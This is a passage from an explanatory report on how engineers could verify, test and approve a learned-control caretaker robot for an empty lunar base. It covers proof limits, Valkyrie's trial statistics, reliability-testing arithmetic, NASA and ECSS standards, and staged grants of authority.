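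The guarantee applies to the generated images. The image generator used for the complete result scored only 0.449 on a measure of structural similarity to images from the driving simulator, where 1 is a perfect match. Akinwande and colleagues built a more faithful generator for colour images, which scored 0.823. With it, they had settled just over 80% of the cells after 550 hours. They trained and tested this generator on simulated images too, so nobody has yet measured how well the proof would apply to images from a real camera.

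### How far this is from a humanoid

A robot with 44 joints has at least 100 state variables: an angle and a speed for each joint, plus 12 numbers for the position, orientation and movement of its body. That is not far above the six drones' 72, but the drones fly freely and follow smooth equations, while a humanoid's equations change with every contact. If each foot can touch the floor at four corners, the feet alone have 256 possible combinations of contact. A one-megapixel colour image also contains about 3,000 times as many numbers as the braking car's image.

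Splitting variables into smaller ranges and checking every combination is impractical for large systems, because cutting each of 100 variables into just two ranges would give about 10^30 cases. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) calls direct verification of motion planners with millions of neurons intractable. It proposes leaving the large planner unverified and verifying a small controller that keeps the robot close to the planned path.

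A caretaker could be built in a similar way. Engineers could prove the release rule, the list of permitted actions and the program that limits wrist force. They might also certify a simple controller for standing still, at least for a simplified body with few state variables. The large network that interprets images and chooses movements would remain unproved. The runtime override would have to contain the network's mistakes, which is hardest while the robot is walking.

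### When the proof is right and the robot still fails

Even a logically correct proof may not hold for the real robot if one of its assumptions is false. Suppose engineers prove that a 136-kilogram robot can stop on a lunar floor without slipping, assuming a friction coefficient of at least 0.5 between foot and floor. The robot weighs about 220 newtons on the Moon, so a coefficient of 0.5 lets its feet push sideways with up to 110 newtons before they slip. If dust reduces the coefficient to 0.3, the limit falls to 66 newtons, and a controller that uses 90 newtons to stop would make the robot slip.

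Errors of this kind can enter at several points:

- **Contact:** The model may treat a hose coupling as either locked or free, while the real one can stick halfway.
- **Sensing:** A jammed force sensor may show that a shelf is carrying the pump when the hand still is.
- **Arithmetic:** The proof may use exact numbers, while the robot's processor rounds them.
- **Requirement:** The rule may demand that the pump is supported but not that it is stable, so the robot may leave it balanced on the edge of the shelf.

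Simplifying a model to make a proof possible can introduce errors. In the competition's drone problems, a small neural network replaces the equations of flight, so a proof of stability applies to the drone only to the extent that the network matches how the drone flies.

*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) concludes that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, and calls the lack of clear requirements a significant bottleneck for verification. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists correct and useful models of the environment among the open challenges for learned systems, along with scale and the limited range of properties that engineers can express.

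One remedy is to prove the property for a range of conditions, such as any friction between 0.2 and 0.8. The proof then still holds if some dust changes the friction, but the controller has to be more cautious, and the region where it is certified to work usually shrinks. Engineers can also turn assumptions into runtime checks, as Cardoso and colleagues did with the rover's wind and radiation readings. A caretaker could press a foot sideways before taking a step and shorten the step if the foot slid. But engineers can monitor only the assumptions they know they have made. Nobody had stated the assumption about the encoder in Robonaut 2's knee monitor until recorded data contradicted it.

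### What AI can add

Engineers reserve models and proofs for small programs partly because writing them takes skilled people a long time. AI systems now write long, computer-checked proofs in mathematics and are starting to help with verification. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, is a tool its developers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. In the main track, it settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and gave no incorrect answers.

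AI could remove much of the labour of proving properties of control software. It could translate control code into a model, suggest certificates and repeat the proofs after every software update, which would be valuable on a mission lasting years. If a separate program checks each proof, engineers do not have to trust the AI that wrote it. AI may also find faster methods, although some cases of a 100-variable problem will still take a lot of computation to check.

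But the competition gave Vibecheck the network and the exact property to prove. For a caretaker, somebody has to write the property, and it is easy to produce a valid proof of the wrong one. If an AI system modelled the shelf so that the pump could never leave it, the original faulty release program would pass. Engineers therefore need to read the assumptions and the property closely, even if they never read the proof. They can also put known errors into the program and confirm that the proof fails.

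An AI system could help here by listing assumptions the engineers forgot, such as those about dust under the feet or a pump hanging from its hose. It could not work out from the code how slippery a dusty floor is, so somebody has to measure the force at which a robot's foot slides on one.

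## Testing the robot and working out what the tests show

Engineers can use a dusty plate and a force gauge to measure how easily one of the robot's feet slides. Testing whether the whole robot can work at an empty base is harder, because no laboratory on Earth combines the Moon's gravity, vacuum, dust and radiation. Engineers therefore test in stages, each of which reproduces part of the mission. They start with the cheapest tests so that they can find errors in a simulator, where a fix may take a minute, before those errors could end a mission on the Moon.

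| Test | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Software errors and bad decisions, over millions of attempts | Anything the simulator omits or gets wrong |
| Injected faults | Whether the robot detects a known fault and reaches a safe state in time | Faults nobody thought of |
| Whole robot in a laboratory | Bad sensors, loose wires, and parts that do not work together | Low gravity, vacuum and radiation |
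| Reduced-gravity rig or flight | Balance, step length and grip at a lower weight | Long walks at the right weight for every limb |
| Radiation and vacuum tests | Chip errors, overheating motors and failing seals | Most ordinary work, because space and beam time are short |
| Field site | Dust, glare, rough ground and operators' mistakes | Low gravity and vacuum, and engineers are close by |
| Low Earth orbit | Launch damage, weightlessness and months of remote operation | Walking, lunar dust and the full radiation of deep space |
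| The Moon | Almost all the hazards acting together | Martian gravity, air and signal delay |

Injecting a fault means causing one on purpose, for example by adding 40 newtons to a force sensor's reading. A robot that copes with the false reading while standing may fall if the same fault occurs while one foot is in the air, so engineers also have to vary the timing. Testing 350 sensors one at a time is manageable, but they form about 61,000 pairs, so engineers have to test most pairs in simulation and only the most dangerous ones on the real robot.

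To simulate reduced gravity, a rig at NASA's Johnson Space Center supports part of a person's or robot's weight with an overhead cable. The cable would have to pull with about 1,110 newtons to leave a 136-kilogram robot with its lunar weight of 220 newtons. But it pulls on the torso, so a 5-kilogram forearm still weighs 49 newtons instead of the 8 it would weigh on the Moon, and the arm motors work as hard as they do in normal Earth gravity. An aircraft flying in arcs reduces the weight of every part of the robot in the same proportion, but only for 20 to 30 seconds at a time.

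Tests in orbit can expose problems that ground tests miss. Rogers notes that Robonaut 2 did not behave in flight exactly as it had in ground tests. The team found a few communication problems on the station, and the flight robot differed subtly from the one engineers used for certification. The Surface Avatar experiment tested supervision over a real space link, but its robots were on Earth. A legged caretaker's first long walk in low gravity would probably take place on the Moon itself.

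### Valkyrie's 33 runs

Valkyrie's bomb-disposal trials show how much engineers can learn from testing a whole robot in a laboratory. Jorgensen, Lanighan and colleagues (2019), in *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response*, gave the robot a nine-part task. It had to walk over stacked and tilted cinder blocks, pass through a gap 44 to 51 centimetres wide, open a car door, step in beside the seat and take out a bag representing the bomb. It then had to carry the bag to a containment vessel, put it on a tray, push the tray in and press a button to close the vessel.

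The operator sat behind a curtain and saw only what the robot's sensors sent. The robot had an hour to finish and was not allowed to drop the bag. Of 33 timed runs, 19 succeeded, 10 ended in a fall, and 4 ended with the robot upright but unable to keep walking.

| Immediate cause of the fall | Falls |
|---|---|
| A toe caught on a cinder block | 4 |
| The robot's estimate of its own position drifted | 2 |
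| An invalid number reached the balance controller | 1 |
| Debris under a foot reduced its grip | 1 |
| The plan included steps the robot had already taken | 1 |
| After an aborted step, the software had the wrong record of which parts of the feet were touching the ground | 1 |

Jorgensen and colleagues also attribute six falls to false readings from the force sensors in the feet. Adding those six to the table would give 16 falls, so the categories overlap. The six are probably the toe stubs and the two cases of drift, because bad force readings can lead to both. The readings shifted with temperature and the direction of the load, so the robot misjudged when a foot had touched the ground. This made its estimate of its own position less accurate, and on difficult ground the estimate could drift by about 10 centimetres. A foot could then hit a block or land where there was no safe foothold.

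In the four runs that ended upright, the walking program paused and did not shift the robot's weight to the next foot. Large errors in following the planned motion, an inaccurate model of the robot, a nearly straight leg and a dragging safety hoist all contributed. The pause is a safety feature, and it helped when the robot bumped into the car door. Away from obstacles, an operator can usually override it safely, but the team stopped these runs to find the fault. On a mission, controllers might have rescued some of them. The hoist, which was there to protect the robot, helped to end runs, so test equipment can itself cause failures.

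The best run took 26 minutes and 49 seconds (1,609 seconds). The robot stood still for 794 of those seconds while the operator waited for a plan, checked it, turned a camera view or lined up a model of an object with the sensor data. Calculating a path over the cinder blocks could take 10 to 40 seconds. Pressing the final button was a small movement, but 64% of the time it took was spent waiting.

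The signal delay to the Moon would lengthen these pauses only slightly. On Mars, a job that needed 50 approvals from Earth would take at least five hours longer. Jorgensen and colleagues concluded that the robot needed better operator screens and more autonomy.

### What 33 runs can show

Valkyrie succeeded in 58% of its 33 runs, but luck can make that figure differ from the robot's long-run success rate. A confidence interval gives the range of long-run rates that fit the result reasonably well.

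If the long-run success rate is *p*, the expected number of successes in 33 trials is 33*p*. The count typically varies by chance by about √(33*p*(1 − *p*)), the standard deviation. A common 95% interval includes every *p* for which the observed 19 successes lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the expected number. At *p* = 0.41, the expected number is 13.5 and the standard deviation is 2.8, so 19 is about 1.96 standard deviations above the expected number. At *p* = 0.73, the expected number is 24 and the standard deviation is 2.6, so 19 is about as many standard deviations below it. The interval therefore runs from about 41% to 73%.

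This calculation assumes 33 independent runs, but Jorgensen and colleagues noticed that similar results tended to occur close together. A badly calibrated foot sensor, for instance, can spoil several runs before anyone corrects it. In an extreme case, the runs would come in groups of three, with every run in a group ending the same way. The 33 runs would then contain only as much information as 11 independent runs, and the interval would widen to about 30% to 81%.

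The hardware and software also varied from run to run, so the 58% success rate is an average over several versions of the robot and may not be the rate for any one of them. The team began counting only once the robot could finish the job in under an hour, so the figure leaves out earlier attempts.

Jorgensen and colleagues say they have since addressed the causes of the failures. If the six runs that ended in falls linked to the foot sensors had all succeeded, the total would have been 25 successes in 33 runs, or 76%. But a run that ended on the cinder blocks never reached the car door, where something else might have gone wrong, so only new runs could show how reliable the improved robot is.

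### How often robots succeed in late 2026

Robots have become much better at handling objects since 2019. In Google DeepMind's factory trial, Gemini Robotics 2.5 packed brackets with 96% success, but nobody outside the company can tell how precise that figure is without the number of trials. The 95% confidence interval would be 87% to 99% for 48 successes in 50 trials, and 95% to 97% for 960 successes in 1,000.

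Abel (2026), in *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5*, points out that a human worker does the same job with practically no errors. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, quotes Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that performance fell very little when the robot moved to the real production line. This result on distribution shift is the trial's most encouraging for a space mission, but the robot had a few weeks of extra training first, and an unexpected repair on Mars would allow no such practice.

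Success also depends on what the robot has to do with an object. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the company's figures for the previous model, released in July 2026. The Apollo robot succeeded in 92% of its attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of its attempts to screw one in. It succeeded in 76% of attempts to pick things up from a shelf and 46% of attempts to pick them up from the floor, where it had to bend down. A caretaker with the same weakness might remove a failed pump and then be unable to install the spare, which would leave the cooling loop in a worse state.

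General-purpose language models can now control robots. In a simulated test described in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes with a Unitree G1 humanoid. For each of ten household and industrial tasks, the model had five practice episodes, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. This tests adaptability better than repeating one scene, but the 100 results are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a task can fail all ten of its episodes.

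The same model did less well with real hardware. The company XDOF tests robots on 16 two-armed tasks, with 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports an average success rate of 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. XDOF's staff record failed grasps and collisions in each trial as well as the final result. Engineers testing a caretaker robot would want the same records, because a robot that completes a task after hitting a pipe has not done it safely.

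Robot control programs have improved very quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks in five benchmarks that the best program completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Nine of the ten best programs in the paper's ranking came out during those three months. A space mission would have to choose between an older program with a long test record and a new one that is probably better but has hardly any record.

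Long commercial deployments add a different kind of evidence because they include wear, shift changes and bored human monitors. In November 2025, the company Figure reported that its Figure 02 humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in over 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina. The forearm, with its tightly packed wiring, was the main source of hardware failures. Figure aimed for more than 99% correct placement and no human interventions in a shift, but these targets don't show how the robots performed. To use such evidence, a mission's engineers would need a record of every intervention, its cause and what would have happened without it.

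### Showing that a serious error is rare

Even a 99% success rate, let alone 96%, leaves a failure rate far above the limit on catastrophic errors, which was about 3.4 per million tasks for a 300-day mission with 3,000 tasks. When errors are as rare as that limit requires, most of the evidence is trials where nothing goes wrong.

If a robot completes *n* trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. They call this the rule of three. After 30 trials without a failure, the upper limit is about 10%, and after 300 it is about 1%. The rule assumes that each trial has the same independent chance *p* of failure, so the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

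The robot would need to complete about 900,000 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below 3.4 per million. XDOF can run 480 trials a day on six workstations, so this would take about five years, and engineers could not change the robot during that time. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 1.4 million trials.

Even a robot that met the target would probably not pass. If its true failure rate were exactly 3.4 per million, it would average three failures in 900,000 trials and have only a 5% chance of completing them all without one. For a 90% chance of passing, it would have to be almost 30 times as reliable as the mission requires.

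Figure's deployment shows the limits of a good commercial record as evidence. Even if none of the 90,000 parts had led to a serious accident, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the accident rate of about 1 in 30,000. That bound is ten times the caretaker's limit, and it would apply only to loading sheet metal in a factory.

A record also loses its value when the software changes. Before GPT-6.2 Astra, XDOF had recorded 143 valid attempts to unfold a T-shirt, all failures. For a robot whose software stayed the same, that would put the success rate below about 2%. Then the new model unfolded the shirt, and the old limit did not apply to it. Likewise, engineers cannot simply carry a caretaker's clean safety record over to the next version of its software, which might be worse in some respect that matters.

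### Why testing alone cannot settle it

Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing can establish the reliability that such software needs. This problem is well known in aviation.

Software doesn't wear out, so a program is either correct or not. But a hidden flaw causes a failure only when certain inputs arrive, and because the inputs vary, the failures look random from outside. Butler and Finelli give the example of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, or one failure every 10 billion hours on average. Waiting for one failure would take an average of more than a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

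They then considered whether engineers could do better by fixing each flaw and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program went from failing on 98% of inputs to failing on less than 0.1% as programmers removed six flaws. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But finding the twenty-third flaw alone would take about 340,000 years of testing, because the later flaws hardly ever cause a failure.

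The caretaker's target, a 1% risk over 300 days, allows about 1.4 catastrophic errors per million hours, roughly 14,000 times the rate in Butler and Finelli's example. They would class it as "moderate reliability". Even so, 900,000 clean trials are too many for a real robot. Littlewood similarly found in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that science can justify only relatively modest claims. Engineers have three ways to replace some of the trials with an assumption.

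Engineers can test the dangerous tasks separately. If only 30 of the 3,000 tasks could wreck the base, each can be allowed a risk of about one in 3,000, and the rule of three requires about 9,000 clean trials. At 480 a day, that takes 19 days. Engineers can reduce the number of trials further by creating the conditions that cause trouble. Suppose a valve sticks 1% of the time and the robot can do serious damage only when it sticks. Ninety clean trials with a stuck valve then provide as much evidence as 9,000 ordinary ones. But the engineers have to be right about how often valves stick, and right that everything they left out is harmless.

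Simulation can supply far more trials, at least for slow decisions. Butler and Finelli accepted that engineers could measure very high reliability in a system that acts rarely and can be tested quickly. A planner that makes ten decisions a day fits this description. If each simulated decision took 10 seconds, 100 computers could run 900,000 of them in about 25 hours. Another program would have to judge whether each decision was safe, and its mistakes would also affect the measured reliability. Simulation helps much less with a balance controller, because it makes 50 or more decisions every second.

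Running the same software in simulation could plausibly have exposed three of the six immediate causes of Valkyrie's ten falls: the invalid number, the repeated steps and the wrong record of contact. But these account for only three of the falls. Simulation would have shown the effects of drifting foot sensors or debris only if somebody had thought to include them. Engineers should therefore compare the simulated robot's behavior, including its failures, with the real robot's. If the real robot trips in 4 of 33 runs and the simulated one never trips, even a million clean simulated runs are very little evidence that the real robot is reliable.

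The third way is to combine tests with other evidence, such as a proof. Suppose the robot completes 3,000 trials in which its learned policy never requests a dangerous force, which puts an upper limit of about one in 1,000 on the rate of such requests. A separate force limiter should block any dangerous request. The engineers have proved the limiter correct, but they still allow a 0.3% chance that it has a flaw. Even if a flawed limiter never worked, the chance of a dangerous force on any task would be 0.001 × 0.003, or 3 in a million, which is just inside the target.

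In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard.

The weakness of the calculation is that the 0.3% was judged rather than measured in a test. Multiplying the two numbers is also wrong if one cause can make both protections fail. For example, a wrist sensor that reads too low could make the policy push too hard and also keep the limiter from detecting the excess force.

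Butler and Finelli made a similar objection to running several versions of a program and taking a vote. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions each processed a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

Tests may not reveal such a link. Suppose three versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures, and engineers might conclude that the versions fail independently. They would then underestimate the risk of a joint failure by a factor of more than 300.

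For a caretaker, the combined argument is still the most promising, provided that the limiter has its own force sensor, engineers test the two together with deliberately false readings, and the number of dangerous tasks stays small. A robot that needed broad freedom to improvise around the main coolant loop would lose most of the benefit of all three methods.

### Learned control in orbit

Several teams tested learned control in space in 2025. Two used Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres wide that uses fans to fly around inside the International Space Station.

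In May 2025, researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory controlled Astrobee, a free-flying robot on the International Space Station, with a policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. They had first tested the policy on the ground with a robot that floated on a thin layer of air above a flat table. That robot could slide and turn only in one plane, while Astrobee could move in every direction. The flight showed that a policy trained in simulation could control a real robot in weightlessness.

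Stanford researchers gave a neural network a smaller role, suggesting a route for Astrobee that a conventional program then adjusted until it met the safety limits. A bad suggestion would slow the planning but should not cause a collision. The network cut the number of calculation rounds by about 60% when the robot had to turn, and by about half when it had to avoid obstacles similar to those the network was trained on. The second result depends on that similarity, and the obstacles on a mission may differ.

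The third test took place on InnoCube, a German satellite no bigger than a large shoebox. On 30 October 2025, a University of Würzburg team let a neural network turn the satellite to a chosen direction. The network, also trained in simulation, did this by controlling the small spinning wheels that rotate it. The first manoeuvre took place during a radio pass of about nine minutes.

These were short tests of robots with simple motion. Smooth equations describe how a floating cube or satellite moves, and if it turns the wrong way, it can usually stop and turn back. None of the three robots had to grip, push or stand on anything, whereas Valkyrie's worst problems began with the forces under its feet. A test closer to a caretaker's work would have a learned policy turn a stiff latch inside the station many times over several months, with a force limiter in place and an astronaut near enough to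 switch the robot off.

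## Approving the launch and extending the robot's authority

A robot could turn latches on the space station for months without showing that it can look after an empty habitat. Somebody has to combine its record there with the ground tests, the proofs and the hazard analysis, and decide whether together they justify a launch. If engineers write the assurance case one task at a time, people who did not build the robot can find gaps in it more easily.

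### An assurance case for replacing a filter

Suppose a caretaker robot with two arms and a wheeled base has to replace an air filter every 30 days, or ten times in 300 days. The filter housing is next to a coolant line, which a hard knock could break.

The claim is that the ten replacements together carry at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving the habitat unusable for the next crew. That limit is a tenth of the 1% risk allowed for the whole mission. The claim holds only if nobody is aboard, the robot runs the software version that engineers tested, a second fan keeps the air moving while the housing is open, and a metal guard covers the coolant line.

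| What has to be true | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The robot opens the right housing | Barcode checks, including tests with wrong and dirty labels |
| The hand never pulls too hard | A proved force limiter with its own sensor, tested with false readings |
| The robot can stop safely at any step | Tests with a fault injected at every step |
| The robot rarely knocks the coolant line | 300 trials without a hard knock |
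| The guard protects the line from a knock | Impact tests with the arm at full speed |
| Controllers find out if the new filter is badly seated | Pressure sensors on both sides of the filter |

The 300 clean trials put an upper limit of about 1% on the chance of a hard knock in each job. If engineers also allow a 1% chance that the guard fails when the arm hits it, the risk of a broken line is about 1 in 10,000 per job, or 1 in 1,000 for all ten jobs. This calculation leaves out the extra margin from the habitat's second cooling loop.

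The strongest objection is that the filters in the trials slid out easily. A filter clogged with lunar dust might stick and then come free suddenly, so that the arm swings back into the guard faster than in the impact tests. A stuck filter would make both a knock and a broken guard more likely, so engineers could no longer multiply the two 1% figures.

They could respond by repeating the trials with deliberately jammed filters and testing the guard at the speed of the recoil. They could also make the robot stop pulling when the force reaches, say, 60 newtons. The old filter would then stay in place, which is inconvenient but leaves the base intact.

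Some risk remains. The figure for the guard is partly a judgement, and the case covers only the accidents that people thought of. In its technical requirements for human-rating, NASA (2023) warns that calculated risk values rest on assumptions and cannot by themselves show that a system is safe.

The engineers who built the robot should not decide whether to accept this risk. At NASA, a programme's manager is normally accountable for such a decision, and Technical Authorities, who oversee safety independently and are funded from outside the programme, review it. Hidden damage would hurt the next crew, who are not present to object. For this reason, both the Technical Authorities and the director of Johnson Space Center, acting on the crew's behalf, must agree before a programme can control a potentially catastrophic hazard without the required failure tolerance. The NASA Administrator grants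 the final certification for a system that carries people.

### Binding rules and advice

Human-rating is NASA's process for showing that a space system is safe enough for people. Its rules cover the habitat and the systems that interact with it during a crewed mission, so they should also apply to a robot that maintains the habitat's life support. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) sets out the rules for deep space.

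Under the technical requirements, the system must survive at least one failure without a catastrophic event. It must also survive one mistaken action by an operator, including a controller on Earth, even after something else has failed. People must be able to monitor and control an unoccupied part of the system remotely where this would prevent a catastrophe. Because it is hard to prove that complex software is free of hazardous behaviour, the system must also have a way to limit the harm from such behaviour.

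These rules protect people more than buildings. NASA defines a catastrophic event as one that kills or permanently disables someone, or destroys a major part of the system in a way that could kill or permanently disable someone. If a robot wrecked an empty base before the next crew left Earth, the loss might not meet this definition, because the crew could stay home. A mission therefore needs a separate limit on the risk of losing the base.

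NASA (2022) sets mandatory software engineering requirements for projects, and a companion NASA standard covers software assurance. Neither specifies how much evidence a learned policy needs. NASA's software handbook offers interim advice until the agency updates its policy. It recommends against using AI in safety-critical applications unless the project has a documented AI safety case and meets other conditions.

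The European counterpart is the *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, the body through which the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry agree on space standards. ECSS sorts software into four categories, from A (most critical) to D. Software whose failure could be catastrophic belongs in category A if nothing else can prevent the harm. If hardware, an operating procedure or other software can prevent the harm, the original software belongs in category B, but any software that provides this protection belongs in category A.

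The handbook does not cover category A, so a learned policy could control a task with catastrophic hazards only if a more trustworthy safeguard backed it up. On Mars, an operating procedure that relied on people on Earth would be too slow for most movements, so the safeguard for those would have to be hardware or conventional software. The handbook also advises, "Do not mitigate ML [machine learning] with more ML". Under that advice, a learned safety filter could help a walking robot avoid obstacles but could not be its last protection.

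The handbook focuses on programs that learn from sets of examples, whereas engineers usually train walking policies by trial and error. It also gives no acceptable error rate for a caretaker. By one rule of thumb, a classifier is very good if it scores above 0.9 out of 1 on a common accuracy measure, though the acceptable score depends on the task. This rule does not help in judging error rates of a few per million.

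More detailed European rules may follow. ECSS (2025) included a machine learning standard, apparently still in preparation, in its October 2025 overview of standards. ESA is funding work on verification methods that could extend the handbook, but the three test cases are spotting unusual spacecraft data, navigating by camera and observing Earth, none of which involves a robot touching anything.

Standards for factory robots are written for machines that stay upright without power, which leaves a gap for a legged caretaker. BSI, the British standards body, describes this gap in a proposal for a new international standard. The proposal has so far led to an ISO draft, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*. The draft applies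 only to industrial workplaces, lists space robots as an example of non-industrial machines, and does not cover ionizing radiation. NASA could still use parts of it for ground tests of balance and falling.

| Document | Latest edition found | Force |
|---|---|---|
| NASA human-rating directive, NPR 8705.2 | C, with Change 2 | Binding on NASA's crewed missions |
| NASA human-rating technical standard, NASA-STD-8719.29 | First edition, December 2023 | Binding where the directive applies |
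| NASA deep-space human-rating requirements, HEOMD-003 | B, May 2024 | Binding on the programmes it covers |
| NASA software engineering directive, NPR 7150.2 | D, March 2022 | Binding on NASA projects |
| NASA software assurance standard, NASA-STD-8739.8 | B, September 2022 | Binding on NASA projects |
| NASA software handbook | Online | Advice |
| ECSS machine learning handbook | First edition, November 2024 | Advice |
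| ISO 25785-1, for robots that must balance | Committee draft | None yet |

These directives also expire. NASA's list gives expiry dates of 10 July 2025 for the human-rating directive and 21 December 2026 for the rules on requesting relief from safety requirements. The software engineering directive expires in March 2027. Newer versions will probably apply to a robot launched around 2029, so its engineers should agree early with the approving officials on which versions to use.

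If NASA classified the caretaker as an ordinary payload, a different directive, now in a new edition as NPR 8705.4B (NASA, 2026), would help determine how much risk was acceptable. Planners should not use that classification to avoid human-rating rules for a robot that opens the crew's coolant loop.

### The Robonaut 2 precedent

Robonaut 2 is the closest precedent for approving a caretaker robot. NASA's Safety Review Panel approved the upgraded robot's safety system as two-fault tolerant, meaning that no two faults together should let the robot hurt anyone. The human-rating minimum is tolerance of one fault.

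A panel could approve a learned policy in the same way, by judging the limits around it instead of every movement it might request. A dangerous command from the policy would count as one fault. The force limiter would then have to work even if one of its sensors had also failed.

However, a fault count does not show how often each fault happens. A motor controller might fail once in several years, while a learned policy might request too much force every week. A robot with such a policy would spend much of its life one fault closer to an accident. The panel should therefore also limit how often the policy may trigger the robot's protections.

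The approval had other limits. Rogers reports that the later repair also closed a non-compliance report (NCR) about the robot's controls on excessive force, a problem that arose when the robot's battery backpack fell behind schedule. The robot had apparently been in orbit with a known non-compliance. Such exceptions can be reasonable, but the people accepting the risk need to see them listed beside the claim of fault tolerance.

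Even after approval, the robot would gain freedom to climb around the station only in stages. Under the project's plan, the "robot must prove itself before each new 'step'". The team expected some people on the station programme to worry about having such a large robot nearby. Rogers accepted that it would move more slowly than some would like.

### Three ways to launch

The most cautious choice is to launch with no learned control in hazardous tasks. A learned program might still inspect panels or suggest plans, but controllers written by engineers would handle valves, hoses and anything near a coolant line. The best argument for this choice is that engineers can read and test these controllers, and can prove some of their properties. However, such a controller may be useless when a bracket has bent or a connector does not match the drawing.

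Learned control within enforced limits would let the policy choose the robot's movements while conventional software restricted its force, speed and permitted actions. This gives the robot more skill without requiring engineers to trust every command. But enforcing the limits takes time and computing power, and a robot may stop halfway through a repair because it cannot find a permitted movement. The limits also fail if engineers have not ruled out a dangerous action that looks harmless.

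Broad learned autonomy would let the robot diagnose problems, invent repairs and carry them out. The best argument for it is that the worst emergency may be one that nobody foresaw, during a blackout when nobody can help. Robots are also improving so fast that rules written today may be too strict by launch. The main drawback is that nobody could put a convincing upper limit on the risk, since the robot could do things that no test had covered. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes significant challenges in extending safety engineering to learned components, even on Earth.

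Doing nothing also carries a risk. Suppose an urgent fault has a 2% chance of occurring during the 300 days and will ruin the base unless the robot repairs it. This figure and the other percentages in the table are assumptions chosen to show how the comparison works.

| Launch choice | Urgent faults the robot can repair | Risk from faults left unrepaired | Risk from the robot's errors | Total risk to the base |
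|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learned control in hazardous tasks | 25% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Learned control within enforced limits | 60% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Broad learned autonomy | 80% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

The most cautious robot causes the least damage itself but leaves the base at greater risk than a robot with limited learned control. Keeping learned control out of hazardous tasks would be safest if the chance of an urgent fault were below about 0.6%. Broad autonomy would be safest only if that chance were above about 8.5%, and a base that likely to suffer an urgent fault needs better equipment more than it needs a more autonomous robot.

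The figure for broad autonomy is the least certain. If the robot's errors added 0.5% instead of 2%, broad autonomy would be the best of the three. Its supporters would therefore need evidence about rare, serious errors, which a higher success rate on ordinary tasks would not provide.

Learned control within enforced limits is the most reasonable starting point for hazardous work, provided the limits pass their own tests. A few jobs, such as opening the main coolant loop, should instead begin with written controllers and approval from Earth. Mission planners could also define emergency permissions before launch, such as letting the robot use a learned policy to reach and close an awkward valve if the pressure is falling and the automatic valve has failed. The managers who accept the launch risk should approve those permissions too, because there may be no time to ask them during an emergency.

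### Earning authority after landing

Launch vibration, low gravity and months in storage can change a robot that passed every test on Earth. After the robot lands, controllers should first check that it can stop, report its condition and restart. Then it can move one joint at a time, lift a known weight and look at targets at known positions.

For Robonaut 2's planned return to the station, Rogers scheduled one checkout session and two movement sessions, plus two spare sessions in case tests had to be repeated. All five would have taken about 11 hours of a trained astronaut's time. An empty base has no astronaut to watch or help, so it needs fixed cameras and a practice panel. The panel could hold a spare filter housing, a valve connected to nothing and a spring of known stiffness.

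The robot would then start with jobs where it can do little harm. Written conditions should determine when it gains or loses authority, so that controllers do not relax the rules because a repair is late. The numbers below are examples.

| Authority | Condition for granting it | Reason to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Test its own joints | Power and communication work after landing | A failed stop or unexplained restart |
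| Inspect without touching | Stops and position estimates match the tests on Earth | A position error above 2 centimetres |
| Carry cargo | 20 inspection rounds without contact | A dropped load or an unplanned knock |
| Replace filters | 30 clean replacements on the practice panel | Unusual wrist forces |
| Work on the coolant loop | A clean record at the earlier tasks, and approval from Earth for each step | Any of the problems above |

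Thirty clean replacements are too few to prove that serious errors are rare, but they can show whether the much larger body of evidence from Earth still applies. Suppose the wrist force peaked above 20 newtons in 5% of trials on Earth. In 30 replacements on the Moon, one or two should exceed that level. Eight would do so by chance less than once in 10,000 sets of 30, so that result would mean the robot was working under conditions that the trials did not represent.

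The robot should be able to reduce its own authority immediately, but only people on Earth should be able to restore it, because a false alarm would delay work but giving the robot too much authority could lead to the loss of the base. Robonaut 2 had trouble with false alarms, so controllers should review the alarm thresholds regularly, and any change should need the same independent approval as other safety changes.

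### Calibration and ageing

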